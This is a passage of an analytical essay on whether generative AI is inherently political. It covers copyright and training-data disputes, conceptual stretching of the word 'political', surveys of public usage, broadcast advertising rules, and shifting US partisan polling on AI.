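Some strong critics of AI companies don't want stronger copyright. EFF, an American digital rights group, treats training as a form of learning and argues that letting rights holders restrict it would endanger freedom of expression. On the left, Rebecca Giblin and Cory Doctorow argued in their 2022 book *Chokepoint Capitalism* that creators sell their work to a few powerful buyers, who can demand any new right as part of the deal. They compare giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies would also take.

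The Trump administration reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its lawyers told Stein that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, which would leave them with an oligopoly. They added that most of the money would go to "old mainstream media companies", because those have published the most. But they did not estimate the fees or take a position on whether a licensing system would be feasible.

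Thomson Reuters v. Ross is the best evidence for this objection. A large incumbent owned the material, used it to train its own AI search tool and stopped a start-up, Ross, from doing the same. Ross announced in 2020 that it was closing because it couldn't afford the lawsuit, almost six years before it lost the appeal. Some authors also oppose the ruling. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a group of authors who want their work to circulate widely, calls it a "disservice to fair use".

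Defenders of licensing reply that free training does little to create an open market, because a right to train on everything is worth most to the few companies that can afford the chips. They can also point out that fees could vary. A law could charge a percentage of revenue, which would cost a start-up little, and exempt researchers and models with open weights.

This reply answers the claim that any payment must entrench the largest companies. It is weaker in the current market, where each company negotiates privately with each large archive, and the richest buyers can easily pay a $250 million fee that no one else can afford. Giblin and Doctorow's objection also still holds, because a revenue-based fee paid to publishers would not reach writers. To change that, the law would have to set writers' share regardless of their contracts, or let them bargain collectively. Collective bargaining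 is risky for freelancers under American competition law.

### Courts, parliaments or contracts

American courts have made most of the decisions on these questions so far. Congress put fair use into the copyright statute in 1976 and wanted judges to be able to adapt it to new technology, so judges aren't exceeding their role. But a court hears only cases brought by people who can afford to sue, and it decides on the evidence their lawyers present. Thirteen authors lost to Meta because they had no proof of market harm, and other authors may beat the company next year with a better expert witness. A judge in an ordinary infringement case is also poorly placed to set up a fund for illustrators who never sued.

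Governments are also trying to influence the courts. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Chamber of Progress, a group backed by large technology companies, asked President Trump to have his officials argue against large class actions in these cases. Eleven months later the Department of Justice filed a brief backing OpenAI on fair use. This was apparently the government's first intervention in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The lobbying may not have caused it, since the administration had favoured the AI industry from the start, and Judge Stein is free to ignore the brief. But the brief's arguments about national security and the power of the old media are about what the country should want, and few of them come from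 the statute.

A legislature can set explicit rules where judges have to infer them. It could allow training but require payment, or require only that quoted work be credited. In March 2026 the White House encouraged Congress to consider a framework for collective licensing, but suggested that the law should not address when a licence is required. Creators could then bargain collectively, but the law would give companies no reason to negotiate with them. The British experience suggests that a parliament can also spend years without reaching a decision while companies continue training.

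Private contracts are the quickest route, and they can provide consent, credit and payment together. But their terms depend on what each side can do without a deal. If Stein rules that training is fair use, OpenAI can keep using old articles for free, and the *Times* will have only its new ones to sell. If he rules the other way, OpenAI will have to negotiate with the *Times*. Whether OpenAI has to pay for the old articles therefore depends on the ruling, even though the articles and the software are the same in both cases.

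The dispute over training data is political as well as legal and economic. Whether the US Copyright Act of 1976 covers training is a legal question, and a court can answer it without deciding whether the statute is fair. The price of a licence is an economic question. But someone also has to decide whether the company or the creator starts with the right, and that decision shifts money and bargaining power between them. The dispute is therefore political in the sense that it concerns power, and in Britain and Washington it has also become a matter for government.

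The technology doesn't determine whether AI companies need creators' permission, since companies offer much the same chatbots in Japan and Australia under different rules. Japan changed its law in 2018 to let companies analyse works without permission in most cases, while the Australian government ruled out an exception for AI training in October 2025.

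## The case that the word is stretched too far

Someone can accept that chatbots lean left, that photographers have lost commissions and that novelists deserve payment, and still think "political" is the wrong word for any of it. People who think so give four independent reasons. They say that the disputes are really economic, legal or ethical, that a dispute can become political without being inherently political, that many uses of AI upset nobody, and that a word covering this much is no longer informative.

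### "They're mostly economical"

Each dispute already belongs to an established field. Labour economists can work out how many junior programmers AI has kept out of a job, and judges can decide whether Meta's training harmed 13 authors. Whether a publisher does wrong by using software to imitate a living illustrator and save her fee is an ethical question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether any politician knows about the case. On this view, calling these disputes political adds nothing, and it could do harm if it led people to expect votes or bargains where they need evidence or law.

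Even the dispute over slant may be partly technical. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines a neutral answer to a controversial question as one that wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views while keeping that approval balanced between them. For the study, 7,434 people gave 208,152 ratings of AI answers. If the definition is right, an AI lab can measure neutrality and train models for it.

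The best reply is that an issue can be both economic and political, as the minimum wage is. A member of EN World, the games forum, pointed out that economics used to be called political economy, and that how to organise an economy is one of the main things elections are about. Legal questions often have a political decision behind them too. American judges who rule on fair use are applying a statute that Congress wrote.

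The same goes for Stray's test. It doesn't assume a single left-right axis, which would help in a country with eight parties, but somebody still has to decide which groups' approval counts. On a question about the Mexican border, a tester might balance Democrats against Republicans, or people who live near the border against people who don't, and the two choices could produce different "neutral" answers.

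This reply shows that political decisions lie behind the economic and legal disputes, but those decisions don't make every question in the disputes political. Whether translators' earnings fell after ChatGPT's release is a factual question, and a socialist and a libertarian should get the same answer from the same records. People who are told that such a question is political may feel entitled to whichever answer suits their side.

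The reply also offers little to someone whose complaint is moral. An illustrator who believes that a company stole her drawings wants it to admit that it did wrong. She may resent hearing that her interest is one of several to be balanced, although Bernard Crick thought the purpose of politics was to conciliate interests.

### Library books, vaccines and the shape of the Earth

One EN World member compared artists' jobs to library books, vaccines and the shape of the Earth, as subjects that people have merely made political. People can take sides over anything, but their politics don't change the shape of the Earth. Perhaps the dispute over AI art likewise reflects only the people involved, not the software.

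The comparisons don't all work, because some of these quarrels are about facts, such as the shape of the Earth or whether a vaccine works, and others are about decisions, such as which books a public library buys or whether a school admits unvaccinated children. Someone would have to make those decisions even if nobody cared about them. AI training requires decisions of this kind too. If everyone stopped arguing about it, developers would still have to choose whether to use an illustrator's pictures without asking, and the choice would still leave one side better off.

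Some theorists treat denying that something is political as itself a political move. A post on the University of Oxford's politics blog describes an old strategy of persuading undecided people that an issue is already settled and doesn't deserve scrutiny. The political theorist Michael Freeden calls this "decontestation". A company that describes its choice of answers as engineering benefits if the public agrees, whether or not it chose the description for that reason.

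This last point is weaker than it seems, because if denying that something is political counts as evidence that it is, the claim can't be disproved. The physicist on EN World who saw nothing political in a detector simulation may simply have been right.

The distinction between facts and decisions also helps only if "political" means concerned with power. If it means openly disputed, there is no difference between becoming political and being political, so the shape of the Earth would be political if enough people claimed it was flat. Most people would see that as a flaw in the definition.

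Researchers who sort large numbers of web pages need a rule that avoids this problem. The codebook in *Improving the quality of individual-level online information tracking* (2024) counts material about the labour market or technology as political if it presents a problem from the perspective of a group or of society, and not only of an individual, even if it mentions no policy. So a post about illustrators losing clients would count, but an illustrator's post about a client who left her would not. The rule is practical, but it makes "political" depend on how somebody describes an event, which is fairly close to what the EN World member was saying.

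### The particle simulator

The physicist's objection was partly practical. People who assume the current dispute is about all of AI may conclude that the simplest remedy is a ban, which would stop weather models and crop forecasts as well as image generators.

Physicists now use generative methods too, which weakens the objection that the particle simulator doesn't count as generative AI because it learns from no author's work. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the ATLAS experiment trains neural networks on particle showers simulated by slower physics software, and the networks then produce new showers much faster. Midjourney does roughly the same thing with pictures. But the ATLAS training data came from a computer, so there is no unpaid author, and nobody needs to judge which answer is fair, because physicists can check whether the new showers match those from the slower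 software.

The claim that generative AI is inherently political is true, at most, of models that learn from large amounts of human expression and answer questions about human affairs. Many computer scientists would readily call other models generative AI too. The narrower claim that chatbots and picture generators are political is therefore easier to defend.

Generative AI also has harmless uses. When somebody asks ChatGPT how to prune an old apple tree, the answer has no significant slant and probably doesn't lose any gardener paid work. Those who call generative AI political can reply that the answer still depends on the work of gardening writers who weren't asked for permission. Similarly, wearing a shirt isn't a political act, but who sewed it and what they were paid can still be political questions.

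That is a good reason to ask how a model came to exist, but it doesn't make every use of the model political. The same reasoning would cover almost anything people do with manufactured objects, including typing on a laptop. The claim makes most sense when it is about particular decisions, such as what to train on, which answers to reward and which workers to dismiss. Someone talking to a model about apple trees isn't making any of those decisions.

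### The milkman and the cow

The fourth objection has a long history in political science. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, Sartori (1970) complained that when scholars moved from studying a few Western countries to comparing the whole world, they made their old words cover the new cases by letting the meanings become vaguer. He called this "conceptual stretching".

Sartori separated a term's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the properties a thing must have for the term to apply. A writer can honestly make a term cover more by dropping a property and keeping the others precise. In an example Sartori borrowed from the sociologist Neil Smelser, "civil service" is useless for describing a society without a formal state, "administration" applies more widely, and "staff" more widely still, because each requires less than the one before. Mair (2008) describes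 this as lightening a concept so that it can travel farther. Stretching a term means widening its extension without admitting which properties have been dropped.

Sartori's test was whether anybody could say what a concept excludes. Some political scientists had built a theory on the "group" without explaining what was not a group, so, he wrote, "never and nowhere shall we encounter non-groups". A concept like that always applies, so we learn nothing from finding that it does. Sartori quoted Hegel's joke about a night in which all cows look black, and added that somebody eventually takes the milkman for a cow. He also warned that if political scientists studied everything "potentially political", the result would be "the disappearance of politics".

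In the sense concerned with power, "political" describes generative AI, but it also describes parish councils and the allocation of office parking spaces. If Sartori is right, calling generative AI political in this sense tells us very little.

One reply is that the power sense of "political" does exclude some things, such as the number of Jupiter's moons and the validity of a proof. It also looks like an honest widening of the governmental sense, because it drops only the requirement that governments be involved.

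The word "political" tends to be stretched when people draw conclusions from it. Someone argues that generative AI distributes resources, so it is political, and that governments should therefore regulate it. The first step uses a broad sense of "political" that doesn't require any connection to government, but the second step assumes that connection. The conclusion may be right, but it needs a separate argument about what governments should do. People who object to the word are often reacting to this shift in meaning, and they have a point.

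In another reply, *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, Collier and Mahon (1993) found Sartori's framework helpful but argued that some useful categories have no property that every member shares. Their members resemble one another as relatives do, and scholars who apply Sartori's rules too strictly may abandon such a category too early. "Political" could well be one of these categories, since strikes, tax cuts and copyright cases overlap without having one thing in common. But resemblance is least helpful in disputed cases. Generative AI resembles tax cuts in some ways and photocopiers in others, and each side will pick the comparison it prefers.

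Defining the word narrowly also has a drawback. Lane and Coles, in *P Stands for Politics, But What Does Politics Stand For?*, argue that the way scholars of political communication define "political" makes their field more relevant to some groups than to others. Someone who thinks politics happens in parliaments will see unpaid housework as a private matter. Illustrators could be overlooked in the same way, since most have no employer to bargain with.

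These replies show that the power sense isn't empty, but they don't make it very informative. Spreadsheets and shipping containers also changed who had work, so calling generative AI political in this sense doesn't set it apart from them. The natural fix is to say that some things are more political than others. But Sartori distrusted talk of degrees unless people had first agreed what they were measuring, and the Oxford post similarly argues that if something can be more or less political, we need to know what is increasing or decreasing.

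Under the power sense of "political", we can at least compare decisions by asking how many people each one affects, how easily they can avoid it and how much say they have. By these measures, a company's choice of default answers for hundreds of millions of chatbot users would be much more political than a manager's choice of spreadsheet software. Calling both decisions political without saying more hides that difference.

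### How people use the word

Much of this argument assumes that "political" has an ordinary meaning that can be stretched. In *What does Political Mean to You?*, Fitzgerald (2012) tried to find that meaning. She surveyed 241 people in Port Huron, Michigan, and Sarnia, Ontario, which face each other across the border between the United States and Canada, according to Evans's *Getting 'political,' whatever that might mean*, an account from Fitzgerald's university. She asked them to imagine that they were editing a political magazine and to pick the political topics from a list of 33.

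Nearly 90 per cent counted tax cuts as political, and 95 per cent said diet pills were not. Among the topics Evans mentions in between, nuclear weapons and global warming ranked highest, childcare came below same-sex marriage, and museum exhibitions came last. Fitzgerald concluded that people count a topic as political if it relates to government, if it concerns what government should or shouldn't do, or if people are fighting about it.

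These criteria match the governmental and contested senses but not the power sense, which is the starting point of the case for calling generative AI inherently political. Tax cuts and childcare both concern who gets what, yet childcare ranked much lower. This gives some support to the EN World member who thought artists' jobs were "mostly" economic, because he was probably using the word as most people do. The power sense can still be valid, just as a physicist's definition of "work" can differ from everyday use, but anyone who uses it in public will probably have to explain it.

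Canadians called more topics political than Americans did, especially childcare, poverty and refugees. Fitzgerald thought this might be because their government does more in those areas. Conservatives called fewer topics political, and she linked this to their wanting less government. If she is right, people disagree over whether AI is political partly because they disagree over what governments are for.

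A larger survey suggests that the word "political" may have no single ordinary meaning. *Casting light on citizens’ conceptions of what is ‘political’* (Görtz, Zorell and Fitzgerald, 2022) used the answers of 1,000 Americans whom the polling firm YouGov had asked the same magazine question about 24 topics in December 2010. Tax cuts ranked highest, with 82.5 per cent calling them political, followed by unemployment rates (75.1) and terrorism (71.7). Cancer research got 21.8 per cent, childcare 19.6 and obesity 13.1. Same-sex marriage, global warming and prayer in state schools split people fairly evenly.

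The researchers then grouped people who had given similar answers, and found five groups:

- 259 people called little except tax cuts political.
- 238 people picked mainly cross-border and contested topics, such as refugees, foreign aid, labour strikes and stem cell research.
- 185 people picked established domestic topics, such as poverty, mortgage rates and the cost of education.
- 172 people called almost everything political.
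- 149 people called almost nothing political.

About one in six respondents thought everything was political, while roughly two in five thought nothing was, or only tax cuts. The first group had the most education and the strongest interest in politics. The researchers admit that some of those who ticked everything or nothing may not have been trying very hard.

Neither study asked about AI, and both are old. The 2010 list included space exploration but no software, so it's hard to guess how people would have classified AI. A rise in unemployment caused by AI sounds like "unemployment rates", which three quarters of respondents called political. One illustrator's lost commission sounds more like childcare, which people seem to have seen as a household's own problem.

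*It's about politics, stupid!* (Podschuweit and Jacobs, 2017), a telephone survey of 804 people in a German city, found that whether people classed a conversation as political depended more on the issue than on the setting. Görtz and colleagues report that about 87 per cent of respondents called conflicts within a governing coalition political, while 65 per cent said so of aircraft noise and 63 per cent of the tram network. People who call a tram network political would probably call chatbots political too.

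No published survey seems to have asked people whether AI is political, but pollsters have asked related questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, September 2026) found that eight in ten American adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority in its approach to AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, September 2026) found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Most Americans now treat AI as political by Fitzgerald's second criterion, which concerns what government should do.

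That inference needs some care, because a pollster who asks how important something should be to the government has brought up the government, which respondents might never have done themselves.

The polls also show that an issue can be political in the governmental sense without being partisan. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI, and one of its analysts said that the demand for regulation was "not a partisan issue". The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also described AI as not polarised, based on an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. However, The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats had since turned sharply against them while Republicans had warmed to them.

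### Whom people blame, and what they do about it

Whether people see a problem as political can affect what they do about it. Görtz and colleagues give the example of a factory that pollutes. Someone who doesn't see pollution as political may hold the factory's owner responsible and never think of asking for regulation. Similarly, an illustrator who sees her lost commissions as purely economic may blame the client or her own prices, and not write to her member of parliament.

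Calling generative AI political doesn't settle which authority should act. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten American voters favoured a careful approach to AI, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it. AP-NORC found that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, more than trusted either one.

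People who apply the label widely also take part in politics more. In the 2010 survey, 54 per cent of the "everything" group had signed a petition in the past year, against 19 per cent of the "nothing" group. The figures were 33 and 10 per cent for boycotting a product or company, and 79 and 48 per cent for voting in the last mid-term elections. *Perceptions of politics and their implications* (Görtz and Dahl, 2021) found a similar link among students at a Swedish university, which held after controlling for political interest and other usual predictors.

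This evidence doesn't show that persuading illustrators to call AI political would get them to sign petitions. Görtz and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which way the influence runs. Someone who joins a boycott for a friend's sake may start to see shopping as political afterwards.

Scholars disagree about whether a boycott is political. Flinders and Wood (2018), in *Nexus Politics*, discuss political scientist Jan van Deth's tests, which ask whether a voluntary act takes place within government, whether it targets government or some collective problem, and, failing those, whether the person means it politically. Suppose two designers cancel the same software subscription, one because the company trained its AI on artists' pictures and the other to save money. By the motive test, only the first acted politically. Other scholars object that motives are irrelevant and often impossible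 to establish. Flinders and Wood think motives matter, but they also look for people building new organisations from below, so they would be more interested in a mailing list of angry designers than in one cancelled subscription.

### Rules that apply once a topic is political

Moderators and broadcasters have to enforce a definition of "political." If EN World's moderators read the forum's ban on politics in the power sense, they would have to close threads about the price of rulebooks, and probably threads about whether a game master should overrule the players. They evidently use a narrower definition, since the exchange about artists' jobs stayed on the site. But a narrow rule also has a drawback, because a freelance illustrator can tell the forum about losing work to AI but can't safely discuss the law that might help.

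Such rules also go against how people talk, since people evidently discuss politics on pages that aren't about politics. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that only 13.6 per cent of posts on non-political pages were political, but there were so many of these pages that they supplied 30.8 per cent of all political posts in the study.

Britain's rules on broadcast advertising are much stricter. The Communications Act 2003 bars television and radio stations from carrying advertisements with a political end, which includes changing the law, influencing government policy and influencing public opinion on a matter of public controversy. In February 2025 many British newspapers wrapped their front pages in the same "Make It Fair" advertisement against the government's plans for AI and copyright. They could not have run it on television. An AI company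 can advertise its chatbot on television because selling a product isn't a political end, but it couldn't run an advertisement there arguing for a copyright exception.

European Union rules that took full effect in October 2025 cover paid messages designed to influence an election or a law. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply. A songwriters' society that wants to campaign for a change in copyright law now has trouble buying online ads, so campaigners who insist that the issue is political may make it harder for themselves to reach the public.

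British broadcasters must also treat matters of political *or industrial* controversy, and matters relating to current public policy, with due impartiality. The first argument of the counter-view is therefore irrelevant to them, because a dispute between studios and scriptwriters over AI would count even if everyone agreed that it was purely economic. The government's consultation on AI and copyright made training data a policy matter too. A presenter may still attack AI companies on air, but the programme or series must include other views. A newsreader can say that a chatbot gave the wrong voting deadline without providing balance.

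American stations have had no comparable duty since 1987, when the federal regulator dropped its fairness doctrine. They do have to keep a public record of who pays for advertisements on national legislative issues.

These rules all rely on the governmental and contested senses of "political", much as Fitzgerald's respondents did. A regulator who adopted the power sense would have to treat an advertisement for a bank loan as political. So a campaigner can be right that AI is political in the power sense, yet the label may have none of the consequences people expect, or the wrong ones. It is safer to say which sense applies to which dispute. The partisan column below describes the United States.

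| Dispute | Governmental | Power | Contested | Partisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes for slant, since the American and Chinese governments both set rules for it. A wrong fact needs only a correction. | Yes. Whoever fine-tunes a model picks the default answers for all its users. | Yes for slant, as the row over Grok's answers showed. Nobody defends a wrong voting deadline. | Largely. Complaints about "woke AI" come mostly from the right, and Stray found that most leading models' default answers lean liberal. |
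| Jobs | Yes. Eight in ten Americans want the government to protect workers, and senators have proposed that companies report AI layoffs. | Yes. Employers decide which tasks to hand over, and only some workers have a contract that limits them. | Yes, over both the size of the losses and the remedies. | Only slightly. Similar shares of both parties want workers protected, according to AP-NORC. |
| Profit | Yes. Tax and competition law affect who keeps the savings. | Yes, almost by definition, since the question is who gets the money. | Yes. People disagree about robot taxes and public stakes in AI companies. | Increasingly. A party gap in views of AI companies has opened since 2024, as The Washington Times reported. |
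| Training data | Yes. Legislatures write copyright law, and the British government has consulted on changing it. | Yes. Somebody has to decide whether the company or the creator starts with the right. | Yes. Creators and companies are fighting over it in dozens of lawsuits. | Not clearly. The Trump administration and some left-wing critics of big business both warn that stronger copyright would help the largest firms. |

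## How party polarisation shapes the discussion

In 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to worry about AI. By September 2026 Democrats were more likely to, and on some questions the gap exceeded 20 points. When someone complains about slanted answers, lost jobs or unpaid authors, listeners may now also try to guess which party that person belongs to.

### How a new issue acquires party sides

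Polarisation means that opinions move apart into opposed camps, while partisan sorting means that people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. Suppose 50 of 100 voters worry about AI, 25 in each party. If 40 of the worried voters later belong to one party and 10 to the other, the voters have sorted, though no more of them worry than before. They have polarised if the mildly worried become alarmed, the mildly hopeful become enthusiastic and few people are left in between.

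Political scientists describe a fairly regular sequence:

1. An issue appears on which the parties have no settled position.
2. Leaders, donors and campaigners on one side take a position, and those on the other side take a different one.
3. Voters adopt the position of their own party, so opinions sort.
4. People start to judge arguments about the issue by who makes them.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) covers the early part of this sequence, using a survey of 129 state legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and a study of how legislatures in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws. Both parties broadly supported action, including regulation, which usually divides them. The survey's response rate was about 2 per cent, so legislators with a special interest in AI may have dominated it, but there was enough support in those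 three states to pass laws.

Legislators had no party line on AI, and a bill's sponsors could choose how to present it. For example, a sponsor might introduce a rule about insurance algorithms as a technical matter for insurance experts and avoid a fight about civil rights. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". They think it became harder as lobbyists became better organised, legislators proposed stricter rules and AI became linked to issues on which the parties already disagreed.

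Experiments on party cues, the signals to voters of where a party stands, support the later steps. Ma and Miles (2025) described the same imaginary free trade agreement to Americans but varied which party backed it. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it.

A 2013 experiment by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested whether good arguments can overcome such cues. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes its design. Participants read strong or weak arguments on each side of a policy. Some learned nothing about the parties' views, some learned that the parties disagreed mildly, and some learned that they were far apart. The last group relied more on their party's endorsement and less on the quality of the arguments, and became more confident in their opinions.

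A voter with no time to study copyright law can sensibly ask what a trusted party thinks of it. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) proves that even people who reason correctly from the same public evidence can move further apart on every question at once, if they are uncertain about several connected things. Relying on a party becomes a problem when it stops someone from noticing that the other side has a better argument.

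### The two parties changed places

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked people whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023. By June 2025 the gap had closed, Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

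Other questions then showed Democrats becoming more concerned than Republicans. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about both the government and the companies. In mid-2026 YouGov (2026) still found only a small party gap over the speed of AI's development, but in September its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a large gap over how serious the risks are. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) described a similar split over speed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, which covers an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults.

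| Poll and question | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Anderson and Bishop): more concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | about 46% | 31% |
| Same question | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| Same question | June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues): little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| Same question | February 2026 | 61% | 74% |
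| Pew: little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| Same question | February 2026 | 53% | 65% |
| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 66% | 71% |
| YouGov: AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | 29% | 53% |
| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders): AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | about 50% | about 75% |

The Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, also found a widening partisan gap over OpenAI. The company's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026).

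Only the repeated questions measure change, and the September polls do not extend Pew's series. They do suggest that the parties agreed in June 2025 partly because their shifting views happened to coincide then. Tech Brew's headline about the parties agreeing was accurate that autumn, but the agreement did not last a year.

Pew's surveys suggest that Americans have divided along party lines over AI more than they have become more concerned overall. The share of all Americans who were mainly concerned was 52 per cent in 2023, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats, so the total barely moved.

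YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 to 61 per cent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

The change of president in January 2025 probably explains much of why Republicans trust the government to regulate AI more than Democrats do. Americans tend to trust the federal government more when their own party runs it, so their answers on AI regulation partly reflect their views of President Trump. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, while 33 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

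The presidency cannot directly explain the new gap over companies. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI has reassured Republicans, and that young people, who lean left, fear for entry-level jobs. Age can explain only part of the rise in concern among Democrats. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points between 2021 and 2025. If a quarter of Democrats were under 30, that would account for about 4 points of the party's 20-point rise.

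Polls on the speed of AI development may show Republicans responding to a political cue. Two-thirds of them thought AI was advancing too quickly at the start of June 2026, but only about half did in late September. By the time AP-NORC published its results, leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had opposed one. The two polls came from different organisations, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. It may also have another cause.

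### Does AI have a natural party?

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did, but within five years Democrats had become more worried. If generative AI inherently favoured one party, we would expect that party's voters to have liked it from the beginning, or at least we would not expect this reversal. The software changed a great deal over those five years, but it is hard to see which change in a chatbot's abilities would have reassured Republicans while alarming Democrats.

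The differences between companies are even stronger evidence that generative AI has no natural party. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar chatbots, yet in 2026 the party gap in reputation was one point for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI. Earlier that year Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Voters seem to have responded to each company's relations with the president, which concern its owners and managers.

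A defender of the natural-party view could answer that the early polls were taken before people had thought much about AI. On this account, opinion has since settled in line with the parties' usual positions, since Democrats usually want to restrain big companies and Republicans usually want to leave them alone. This answer is somewhat persuasive, and it fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that bipartisan cooperation weakened once AI became linked to the parties' existing disputes.

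Which party people associate with AI may depend on the dispute they connect it with. A debate about AI and corporate power may divide voters differently from one about children, religion or foreign competition. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios that the public had seen big technology companies as progressive for a decade before most AI firms shifted to the right.

The reversal is evidence against treating either party's present attitude as a consequence of the technology. It doesn't weaken the claim that generative AI is political in the power sense, because someone still has to choose a chatbot's default answers, whichever party's voters complain about them.

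### Where voters still agree

Majorities in both parties want more AI regulation, though the Republican majority is narrow. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of Democrats, 72 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey covered 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026.

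Specific proposals for regulating AI also have support in both parties. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities in both parties supported five proposals before Congress, even though respondents considered the argument that regulation might harm innovation fairly persuasive. A 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, described in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, found that 64 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. Quinnipiac University found that 91 per cent of Americans considered guardrails for AI important and that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

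Some accounts exaggerate this agreement. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* says that Annenberg's party gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing", but Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little. On whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, the gap was 65 points. That was the smallest gap among the survey's eight policy areas, but it looks small only beside the gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

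The size of the partisan gap also depends on how pollsters group answers. The University of Wisconsin–Madison found that 84.2 per cent of Republicans, 85.2 per cent of Democrats and 86.8 per cent of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov's 24-point gap counts only people who called the risks "very serious". Most people in both parties think AI is risky, but they differ over how serious the risk is. A campaigner could therefore make the parties look united or divided by accurately quoting one poll or the other.

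In AP-NORC's poll, the parties agreed about protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but Republicans were more likely to give high importance to economic growth and to competition with countries such as China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. The agreement could therefore weaken when a government has to choose between these goals. A rule that slowed the replacement of office staff with AI might protect workers but reduce growth, and pollsters can't tell from a question about workers alone which of the two a voter would give up.

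### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls appear to conflict on which party benefits from AI as a political issue. In September 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage" among 1,074 likely voters. In AP-NORC's poll a week later, four in ten adults trusted neither party and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. In March, Smith's *Poll* (2026) had reported for NBC News that registered voters thought neither party was doing a good job on AI policy.

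Much of the conflict between polls comes from differences in the questions and the people asked. In AP-NORC's figures, roughly 40% of adults trust one party more than the other. If they split 24% to 16% for the Democrats, the Democrats would lead by 8 points among all adults, but a pollster who reported only those who picked a party would show a 20-point lead, 60% to 40%.

The pollsters also sampled different groups. Adults who rarely vote are probably more likely to say they trust nobody, and a survey of likely voters leaves many of them out. General enthusiasm for a party can also raise its ratings on AI. In the same month, Rasmussen had Democrats eight points ahead for Congress and leading on national security, which Republicans have usually considered their own issue. Its AI result may reflect the Democrats' popularity that year more than their AI policies.

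Annenberg's comparison of Harris and Trump has a similar problem, because most people answer questions about presidential candidates along party lines. AI regulation nevertheless drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24 per cent. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. In AP-NORC's poll, only about half of party supporters said their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten said neither was.

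### What people expect AI to do

People disagree about AI partly because of party, but also because of their own ideas about who will gain and who will lose. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, studies these ideas using a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians that YouGov carried out in November 2023. The survey asked whether AI would help or replace workers, and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality. The researchers then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group people whose answers followed similar patterns.

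Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, names the four groups:

- **Complementers** see AI as a tool that makes workers more capable.
- **Substituters** expect it to replace workers.
- **Skeptics** doubt that it will have the effects people promise.
- **Uncertains** have not made up their minds.

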